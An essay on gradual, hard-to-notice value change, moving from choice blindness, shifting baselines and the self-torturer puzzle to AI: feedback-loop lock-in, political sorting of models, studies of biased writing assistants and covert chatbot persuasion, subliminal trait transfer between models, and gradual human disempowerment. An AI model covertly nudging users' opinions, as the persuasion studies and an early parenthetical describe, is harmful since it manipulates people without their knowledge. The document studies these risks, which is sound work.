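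A wrong memory can also push a change further. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly alter some of a person's answers and present them to him as his own. People who came to believe they had held a different view, and made up reasons for it, sometimes went on holding it. So someone who has drifted slightly and thinks he was always there may start to defend the new position. (A chatbot that moved its users' opinions a little at a time could benefit from the same mistake.)

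People born after a change have no earlier view to misremember. They take the conditions they are used to as normal and measure further change from there, which researchers call a shifting baseline. Baselines can also shift within one lifetime. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes the worry that people might reset their idea of normal weather every few years and never become alarmed about the climate. It cites work by Frances Moore and colleagues on how quickly unusual temperatures stop seeming remarkable.

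The same group tested whether a different display would help in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025). They told more than 700 Americans about a fictional town whose people skated on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The two trends were equally strong, but people who saw the yes-or-no graph thought climate change had affected the town more. SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the average ratings as 7.5 out of 10 for the yes-or-no graph and 6.6 for the temperature graph. With data from five real lakes, they were 7.8 and 6.7.

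A follow-up experiment suggested why. Of those who saw the yes-or-no graph, 73 per cent said that the pattern had changed noticeably at some point, against 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues call this an illusion, because the underlying trend was gradual. A yes-or-no graph could help people notice the slow loss of a custom, for example by showing whether a village held its harvest supper each year. But it could also make a change that slowly became harder to reverse look as if it had crossed a threshold, and lead reformers to think they had missed their chance on a particular date.

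### When each step is too small to resist

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), by the philosopher Warren Quinn, describes a man whom better perception would not help. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try any settings he likes before returning the dial to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up by one, earning $10,000 for each move up. He may never move it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so the money always seems free. But at 1,000 he would be in constant pain for the rest of his life, and he would gladly return all $10 million to have the device off.

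His preferences form a loop. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He can compare the two ends of the dial every week, so he doesn't lack information. His position is dangerous because of the rule against moving back. If he could turn the dial down, he could carry on until it hurt and then retreat. Instead, every move up takes him past a small point of no return that doesn't feel like one.

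Defenders of standard choice theory, which doesn't allow such loops, reply that at least one of his weekly preferences is a mistake. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy point out that adjacent settings must differ in some detectable way. If he tried each setting many times, he might call one "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) compares the case to pollution, where economists look for the level at which one more unit starts to do more harm than good.

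An example with invented numbers shows both the strength of this reply and its limits. Suppose n payments are worth 20√n to the man, since each extra $10,000 matters less to him than the last, and n steps of pain cost him n. His net gain is then

20√n − n

which reaches its highest value, 100, at setting 100. It is back to zero at setting 400, and at 1,000 it is about −368. So there is a best place to stop. But the first step past it costs him only 0.0025, and after ten steps too many he still has 99.8 per cent of the best result. He could be well past the right setting before he had any evidence of it.

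Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object that some cases have no such turning point. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure, the smoker faces the same choice each time. They think living a comfortable life is a vague project, with no exact line between success and failure. The self-torturer therefore didn't have to refuse any particular step, but the whole series of steps is irrational. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the puzzle may only be a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. If so, the puzzle gives no special reason to revise choice theory.

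Quinn answered that the man should choose a sensible stopping point at the start and keep to it unless he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain the man's mistake if he never made a plan. A man who just assumed he would stop in time, and ended up at 1,000, has still gone wrong, though he broke no plan. White would judge him by the plans that would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. White's version suits gradual value change best, because a society usually hasn't agreed on a limit in advance. An assessor can still ask what limit people would reasonably have set.

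Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose a good stopping point in advance. The man can sample the pain for an afternoon, but he can't know what it is like to live with it, or with the money, for years. By the time he has learned enough, he may have gone too far. This is a good reason to revise a limit as he learns more, but a weaker reason to have no limit, especially when he can't go back.

The self-torturer knows what he has lost, as did the Ithacans, who still wanted their train. If each turn of the dial also made him mind pain a little less, he might reach the highest setting and think he had chosen well.

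Something similar can happen in law, where voters and legislators face a long series of small proposals. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, described several ways one legal change can lead to another. He later republished one part on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, as *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes*. His example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody expects the ban to have much effect on crime or on gun rights, so most voters don't care. They save their attention for bigger questions and follow whichever politicians, newspapers or interest groups they usually trust. Legislators with a budget to pass do much the same. Reporters prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one, so the later steps may get the least coverage.

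These mechanisms favour small changes that have elite support or a committed minority behind them, not change in general. Voters who defer to experts will also defer when the experts oppose a proposal. Volokh notes that abortion rights might erode in this way in a state where opponents of abortion are better organised, just as gun rights might in a state where the media favour gun control.

People who do see where the steps are leading also risk looking extreme if they object. *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* points out that a neighbour who gives time and money to fight a minor ban looks like a bit of an extremist to anyone who doesn't expect wider bans to follow. Courts can also move by small steps. *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes* explains that legal rules are often vague at the edges, and that judges can extend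 a precedent a little beyond its original terms.

Volokh's evidence is thin. He quotes a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported banning assault weapons and thought it had to happen "one step at a time". The quote shows that one campaigner believed in small steps, but not that they work better than large ones. Volokh also points out that if some people fight every tax rise, raising a tax from 20 to 40 per cent in one battle may be easier than winning ten battles over two points each. Small steps are therefore most likely to succeed on matters that few people feel strongly about, where an assessor is also least likely to look.

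### When nobody answers for the total

The self-torturer can stop by himself, but no Ithaca traveller could have saved the railway alone. Suppose that a country has forty newspapers, and each is thinking of dismissing its court reporter. Every editor can see that soon no one will be watching trials, and regrets it. An editor would learn nothing new from a better graph, and if he resolved on his own to keep his reporter, he would pay the whole salary to save one-fortieth of the coverage.

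The editors lack an agreement, or somebody with authority over the whole change. They might fail to reach an agreement even if all of them wanted one, because people often hide their real views and each editor may think he is the only one who minds. An assessor should therefore ask who would be at fault if the whole change turned out badly. If each person named controls only a small part of the change, more information is unlikely to stop it.

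### Comparing with a fixed date

When the trouble is that people don't perceive a change, the obvious check is to compare the present with a fixed, dated baseline and not with last year. Suppose that a practice loses 2 per cent of its remaining followers every year, and that people notice only losses of more than 5 per cent. Year by year, they never notice anything. After 50 years the share that remains is

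0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent of the original. How much of the loss an observer sees in year 50 depends on what he compares it with.

| Baseline | Loss seen in year 50 |
|---|---|
| One year earlier | 2% |
| Ten years earlier | 18% |
| 25 years earlier | 40% |
| Year 0 | 64% |

Someone who compares each year with year 0 would see the loss pass the 5 per cent limit in the third year. The row for 25 years shows how a loss can go unnoticed across generations. Parents see 40 per cent of the practice disappear in their time, and their children see 40 per cent of the remainder disappear. Each generation might describe its own loss accurately without either knowing the total.

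A fixed baseline also makes measurement errors matter less. A yearly survey that is usually wrong by three points either way can't reliably detect a fall of 2 per cent, but it would almost certainly detect a fall of 64 per cent. A fixed baseline also lets people set a limit in advance, as White's argument recommends. They could agree in year 0 to hold a review once a tenth of the practice had gone, which would happen in the sixth year. However, the comparison measures only how far things have moved, not how hard it would be to reverse the change. A custom that has lost most of its followers may be easy to revive if the rest are willing to teach it.

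Old texts can serve as baselines because their wording is fixed. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which words such as "bullying", "prejudice" and "trauma" became more common. The meaning of "addiction" also shifted from drugs towards activities such as gaming. Someone comparing articles from 2017 and 2018 would have been unlikely to notice these changes.

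The ethics board experiment suggests another method. A board could keep a set of real proposals from one year, along with its decisions, and have new members judge the proposals every few years without seeing those decisions. If the new members decided differently, the board would know that its standard had moved and could ask whether anyone had intended the change.

### Where the comparison fails

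A baseline exists only for things somebody thought worth recording. Grace Liu, who led the lake study, searched newspaper archives in Princeton and found that skating on the local lake had declined steeply over the past century. She could find this because earlier editors thought skating was news. Few papers would have reported how often neighbours lent each other money without a contract, so the archive may not show whether that custom declined too. People also tend to stop measuring what they no longer care about, so a record may end just as the loss speeds up.

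The person reading the record also brings present values to it. A historian who counts acts of cruelty in the newspapers of 1950 will probably include some that readers at the time would have called discipline. He then finds more cruelty in the past than they would have, and a larger fall since. He could try to apply the 1950 meaning, but the students who tried to keep their idea of blue constant could not do it even for an hour. Old verdicts on particular cases are safer evidence than old words, because the historian can see what people at the time decided as well as what they called it.

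Even a perfect record would not show whether a change was for the better. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* notes that some people see the growing concern with bullying, prejudice and trauma as moral progress, while others see it as over-sensitivity. Both sides can agree on how much these concepts have widened. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such widening is good, but their results show that concepts can widen merely because bad cases have become rare. People may also have found good reasons to widen a concept, so the widening alone is not evidence for or against their having learned something.

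The experiment with increasing numbers of blue dots suggests a way to tell whether a standard drifted or was changed for reasons. If it moved only because people see fewer bad cases, it should move back when they see more of them. A standard that people adopted for reasons should persist, and they should be able to state the reasons. In principle, an ethics board could test this by giving some reviewers a batch with many bad proposals and seeing whether they still reject the ambiguous ones. The test works less well on a whole society, because a standard may also persist because laws and careers now depend on it. And people raised entirely within the new outlook can give reasons for it that they find convincing, even if their grandparents drifted into it.

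## Checking how values pass between AI models and their users

A board that rejudges its old cases relies on a record that later drift in its standards could not alter. Such records are harder to find when large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, are involved. Developers train these models on what people have written, then adjust them according to which answers people prefer. The answers change some people's minds, and what those people then write and prefer helps train the next model. If models and people influence each other strongly, a view could spread mainly because this loop keeps repeating it. People who hold the view would see that both the model and the public agree with them, and might take these for two independent sources of support.

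### When an echo passes for evidence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this loop will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that are hard to correct. Its mathematical version has N agents (one AI model and N − 1 people) who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the depth of a lake. In each round, every agent takes its own rough measurement. The people never talk to each other, but each tells the AI model what they believe and how sure they are. The AI model combines these reports into one estimate, which everyone then combines with their own measurements.

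The trust matrix is a table W, in which the entry in row i and column j gives the weight that agent i puts on agent j's report. A weight of 1 means that i takes the report at its claimed precision, and a weight of 0.1 means that he counts it at a tenth of that. The AI model gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI model's estimate a weight of λ₂, and all other entries are zero. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means that an agent is sure. If p lists the precision that each agent has from his own measurements, and q the precision of his overall belief, then

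q(t+1) = p(t+1) + W q(t)

The mistake is in the last term, where a person adds the AI model's estimate to his own evidence as if it were new, although it already contains what he reported earlier. He counts his own measurements twice, reports the inflated result, and later gets it back mixed with other people's results.

On each trip from the AI model to the people and back, an old belief returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, because each of the N − 1 people takes in λ₂ of it and passes back λ₁ of that. The threshold is therefore

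(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

With 100 people and one AI model, N = 101. If both weights are 0.09, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. After 20 trips, the echo of an early mistake shrinks to about 1.5 per cent of its original size, and beliefs converge on the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the echo grows to about 45 times its original size after 20 trips. New measurements can't correct an error that grows this fast, so everyone becomes sure of whatever the early measurements happened to suggest.

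Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, but they concede that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so having millions of users may not make it easy to meet. Suppose the AI model divides a fixed total weight c equally among its users, so that λ₁ = c/(N − 1). The condition then becomes cλ₂ > 1, however many users there are. The theorem also proves only that the shared belief will differ from the truth, and the difference may be small. With a hundred people measuring independently, most of their early errors cancel.

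Whether the error is permanent depends on who is trying to correct it. A critic who can only supply contrary evidence falls further behind, because the amount he needs doubles about every four trips. Under the same equations, however, the echo fades if trust falls. If both weights dropped from 0.11 to 0.09 after those 20 trips, the echo would return to its original size about 18 trips later. A developer can reduce how much the AI model learns from its users, and so may still be able to correct the error after the critic has passed his point of no return.

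Users could also trust an AI model less if they found out it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared two experiments on this. In one, people learned after each conversation whether the advice had been right, and they came to rely more on a good assistant than on a bad one. In the other, 144 students got no such feedback, and their reliance did not change with repeated use. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. People rarely get feedback on moral questions, so they may never learn to switch less often on those.

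### What carries over to values

A theorem about converging on an error assumes there is a fact to be wrong about, such as the depth of a lake, and that measurements are evidence about it. There may be no such fact about values, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. Someone who believes in moral truths can still use it by treating each person's experience as rough evidence about those truths.

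People who don't believe in moral truth have to drop the talk of error and keep the part about responsiveness. Below the threshold, people's continuing experience shapes the common view, while above it, early opinions decide the outcome and later experience hardly counts. A society could object to this loss of responsiveness because most people would want their experience of living by a norm to be able to change their opinion of it. It could also object that the approval from which the AI model learns partly reflects the model's own earlier output. This argument seems sound, but it shows only why lock-in of values would be bad, not that opinions about right and wrong add up the way measurements do.

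### The simulation and the chat records

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in ordinary language, with 100 agents played by a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano. The agents started from opinions that Reddit users had posted on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model summarized all the opinions, and the agents then revised their views. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, they started with an average position of about 0.5 out of 1 and ended up near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

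Simple averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so something about the language model probably pushed it away from that value, perhaps a bias towards popular or confident statements. A population made up only of copies of one model may also agree too easily. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised each other's stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better.

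Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website where people could use ChatGPT's models for free if they agreed to share their chats. They used 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over one year, all from before 2025. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly picked concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if that branch is the whole tree, and 0.5 if it typically contains a thousand concepts. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

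Over the year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A loop that always narrows people's ideas would not produce opposite trends. The results were clearer on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Each time, the trend in diversity bent downwards, and other influences seldom change on the same day. Qiu and colleagues also tracked the most active 1 per cent of users individually, to check that the shift did not merely reflect a change in who used the site. All six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

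Even a definite bend would be evidence that models affect users, but it wouldn't show the other half of the loop, in which users affect models. A new version could change what people type by giving shorter answers or being better at programming, whether or not the developer had trained it on their earlier opinions.

WildChat's users are also unusual. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in a later and larger release, nearly 95 per cent of users had only one conversation, and that users knew others would read their conversations. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Copilot users as a group changed a good deal over six months, but mostly because newcomers behaved differently, and individuals changed much less. The study measured tasks and writing rather than moral views, but it shows how a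 trend among users can arise even when individuals change little.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* that people's requests, especially their wording, became more like their own earlier messages over successive sessions. This might only mean that people had found phrases that worked.

### A loop that divides

A newer test uses political opinions, so it doesn't depend on questions having correct answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) further trained two copies of the same language model on simulated feedback drawn from American opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90 per cent Democratic and the other's was 90 per cent Republican. They then asked both copies 160 survey questions that were not in the training. They ran the test on three language models,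 and the two copies disagreed on an average of 12, 21 and 41 per cent of the questions, depending on the model. In all 15 runs, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

The researchers chose such lopsided audiences to make any effect visible. Gentler training of two of the models produced disagreement on only 3 to 4 per cent of questions. Mixing the feedback also reduced disagreement in a trial with a smaller model, from 32 per cent when each copy learned from its own audience to 4 per cent when both learned from the whole population.

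Törnberg and colleagues then simulated 5,000 users choosing among four AI models. Users preferred models closer to their own politics, and each model moved towards its audience. All the models were also pulled back towards a common baseline. When users and models both responded strongly enough relative to this pull, small initial differences grew. The initial positions almost entirely predicted the final ones, with a correlation of 0.97, although no provider in the simulation had set out to serve one party.

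Their evidence that people sort themselves comes from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which political party predicted the choice of AI model even when people earned money for accurate answers. The loop also requires people to choose between two copies because of differences that feedback created, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

If it holds, the result is two hardened camps rather than one uniform public. The population's overall diversity might then stay the same or even rise while each camp became harder to leave. An assessor who tracked only overall diversity would miss this.

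Pooling everybody's feedback might prevent the split, but it makes everyone depend on a single source. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses equations to describe an AI system that learns from people's beliefs while they learn from it. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's beliefs can be relied on to make the public better informed than it would be without AI. Several local systems, each specialising in one topic, reliably improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. These equations, too, assume that there is a truth to learn. Slower updating would help in both cases, since it gives people time to bring in their own experience and weakens each audience's pull on its model.

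### How far AI models move people

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that AI models could influence people considerably. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes one of the first, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the bias, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

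Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated this with 2,582 people and other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first of the study's two experiments. Even the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted none of the suggested words changed their opinions. Most people thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

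*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 19 writers, helps to explain this. Suggestions appeared whenever writers paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what they thought. They then judged the suggestion instead of finishing their own idea. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but people may not edit much. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults were given AI-written paragraphs expressing their political opinions and asked to edit them until they were right. They changed only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly very little. Some of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, but a developer who later collected them would have mostly AI-written text under a person's name.

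These experiments measured opinions soon after people had written on a topic the researchers chose. In ordinary use, the topic may rarely come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users to have that conversation.

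This is the best evidence so far on covert influence in daily use, and it counts against any claim that chatbots are quickly reshaping political views. It is less reassuring about change over decades, because the total depends on how much of each small shift lasts. A shift of 1 point every eight weeks would add up to 6.5 points a year if none of it faded, but influence does fade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of an open conversation remained after a month. Suppose each month of covert persuasion adds the same amount, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives from one month to the next. A shift of 1 point after two months would then level off at about 1.2 points, even if the persuasion never stopped. If instead the 40 per cent left after a month were permanent, opinion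 would keep drifting, and a follow-up after one month can't show which case is true.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that AI systems now persuade better than champion debaters in experiments, yet there is no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. That is a fair objection to fears of sudden mass conversion. But a drift of a point or two would be much harder to detect, so its apparent absence is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

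### How traits pass from one model to the next

A leaning can also pass between AI models without changing anybody's mind. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and the public web contains more and more of this text. Developers can filter out text that expresses an unwanted trait, but this doesn't always work.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

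Some algebra shows why a common starting point matters. Let δ be the small difference between the older model's internal settings and those of the new model before training, and let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the settings. The older model's outputs then differ from the new one's by about Jδ. One small step of training to imitate them changes the new model's settings by a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. The component of this change in the direction of δ has the same sign as

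δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which is never negative. So whatever the text is about, this step never moves the new model away from the older one, and usually moves it closer. If the new model had started elsewhere, its outputs would respond to its settings differently, and copying the same numbers need not move it towards loving owls.

Hidden inheritance of this kind is therefore mainly a risk among successive models from one developer or products built on the same base model. But any model can learn to imitate opinions stated openly in the text.

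Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add that part of the loop runs through people. A developer can remove AI-written text and keep archives from before chatbots existed, but can't remove the influence of chatbots on people who write every word themselves. Words typical of language models have already turned up in people's speech on podcasts. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that there is little evidence yet of people widely handing their decisions over to AI, so it is uncertain how much this matters for values.

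### What an assessor could measure

An assessor could track diversity by putting the same moral questions to the same people every year, and to each new version of the main AI models. Surveying the same people separates changes of mind from changes in who uses the product, which the WildChat totals could not do. The assessor should report the spread of answers within each political or cultural group as well as across the whole population. Qiu and colleagues note that developers are well placed to run randomised trials. A developer could keep some randomly chosen users on the old version for a few months after the others get the new one. If answers narrowed only among users of the new version, the update would be the likely cause.

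The number of providers can mislead. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, and one divided by that sum gives the effective number of suppliers. Ten products with a tenth of the market each count as ten suppliers. If eight of them use the same base model, the shares by base model are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, and the effective number is 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Counting by base model is more informative because hidden traits pass most easily between models with a common base. Separate base models can still give much the same answers, so an assessor should compare their outputs too.

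The share of training data that earlier models have shaped is the hardest to find out, and it may matter most. Suppose that each new model acquires a slight leaning b of its own, and that a fraction f of its training data reproduces the previous model's leaning in full. Over many generations the leaning builds up to

b + fb + f²b + … = b/(1 − f)

At a share of 20 per cent this is 1.25 times b, at 50 per cent twice b, at 80 per cent five times b, and at 90 per cent ten times b. There is no threshold below 100 per cent, but each further rise of the same size adds more than the last, so it would be easier to limit the share early.

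Developers could record how much of their data came directly from AI models, which would give a lower bound on f. A record of origins also helps prevent double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to use information about where each report came from. After the same evidence had been retold eight times, the models' confidence had drifted about 90 per cent less than with ordinary training. But somebody has to supply that information, and a person who repeats an opinion months later may not remember that he got it from a chatbot.

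## Checking whether institutions can still do without their AI systems

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o language model from ChatGPT. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations carried on with newer models. An institution that has worked with a model for years may be able to swap it for another almost as quickly. Going back to working without one takes much longer, because by then the institution has stopped hiring people who know the work, signed contracts that depend on the system's speed, and stored its records in formats that suit the software.

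A system's priorities can also outlast it. Suppose a city buys software that ranks tenants' complaints by how likely they are to end in court. Inspectors start at the top of the list and rarely reach the bottom. Managers set targets for closing top-ranked complaints, trainers teach newcomers to spot them, and tenants learn to mention a lawyer. After ten years the office judges how serious a complaint is by its legal risk, although the council never voted for that. If the city then switched off the software, staff would still put legal risk first, out of habit and to meet their targets.

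In 2026, the US Defense Department had trouble removing an AI model whose rules it disliked. The department used Anthropic's model Claude for research and for sorting intelligence. It wanted Anthropic to lift some limits on military use, but Anthropic refused, citing concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. In June, it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August but did so only in October because several of its systems relied on the model, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

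Eight months is not long, but the department had a huge budget and other suppliers eager for the work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court also took its side in September. A town council might need longer. The department also replaced Claude with other AI models. This showed that it could do without one supplier, but not that its analysts could sort the same intelligence by hand. It objected to Claude's rules because they blocked uses it wanted, but users might never notice a rule that only made a model rank some reports above others.

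### When institutions stop needing people

Dependence is not harmful in itself. Nobody could shut down the power grid without enormous harm, and hardly anyone wants to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect AI to become equally hard to switch off. In this gradual hardening, each new system saves time or money, firms then need more AI to keep up with the pace the last one set, and people lose the skills to take over again. But unlike the grid, AI systems make decisions, so dependence on them can change whose wishes count.

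*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need them. American workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms mostly make things that people want and can afford. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideologies have had a limit, because those that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. AI could weaken all of these ties by doing the work that people do now.

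A state that steps in to repair a failing economy can turn the economic problem into a political one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People still eat, but they now live off payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The same thing happens if the state protects people from manipulative AI content by deciding what they may see. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them grow further.

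Their best historical evidence comes from states that get their revenue from oil and so can ignore their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. If so, rights that people secure while governments still need their citizens may survive after that need ends, which strengthens the case for acting early.

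*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions come to see human deliberation as a waste of time and hand more over to AI, until people can no longer contest its decisions. Losing skills does not by itself make this irreversible, because people can relearn them if someone pays for the training. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that delegation is not permanent while people keep the right to decide, some alternative to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

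On Kulveit and colleagues' account, the decisive step would come when a government can raise money, run its offices and keep order without the public's cooperation. Before that, people who want a change back can strike or withhold taxes, and officials can refuse orders. Afterwards, they might still be able to relearn the work but have no way to make anyone let them do it. AI surveillance might also let the state break up protests before they grow. Dependence on AI makes a reversal harder to carry out, while disempowerment also leaves the public less able to bring one about. The public can then pass its point of no return even if going back has stopped getting technically harder.

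### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse them, so society slides towards disaster almost unopposed. Historically, people who lost out from new technology often fought back. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The people whom AI displaces may be better at organising, since many are skilled professionals. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how people develop or use it.

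The objection that Kulveit and colleagues neglect resistance is largely fair. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they propose limits on what AI systems may decide or own, but they spend much more time on why resistance might fail than on how it might succeed.

Events in 2026 support Jedlička's claim that people will fight over AI. He cites attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and in July employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help pace AI development. The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic shows that a government can force out a system it has come to rely on, but other AI models then took over the same role. Thousands of people also protested the removal of GPT-4o, which fits Jedlička's expectation that some people will become loyal to AI and defend it. Resistance can therefore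 increase dependence as well as reduce it, and an assessor should check which it has done.

The best reply to Jedlička is that successful resistance now is weak evidence that resistance would succeed later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people have fewer ways to influence a system as it excludes them. For example, when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, they won limits on its use because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write acceptable scripts, a strike would cost the studios much less. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades.

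He could answer that people who see the danger coming will act while they still have leverage. They might, so gradual disempowerment is not inevitable, but it could become irreversible if they wait too long. His point about different countries is more reassuring. A country that kept people in charge of its hospitals would also keep people who could teach other countries to run theirs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such countries would fall behind economically, in which case they might not hold out long enough to help.

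### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. Users protested within hours, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the early protest. About 13 per cent of the posts described depending on the model for work, and 27 per cent described an attachment to it, often as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not represent users in general.

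GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model two weeks later. It said that newer models now had the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate how many people wanted it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI had restored the model for paying users, so most people may not have been able to choose it.

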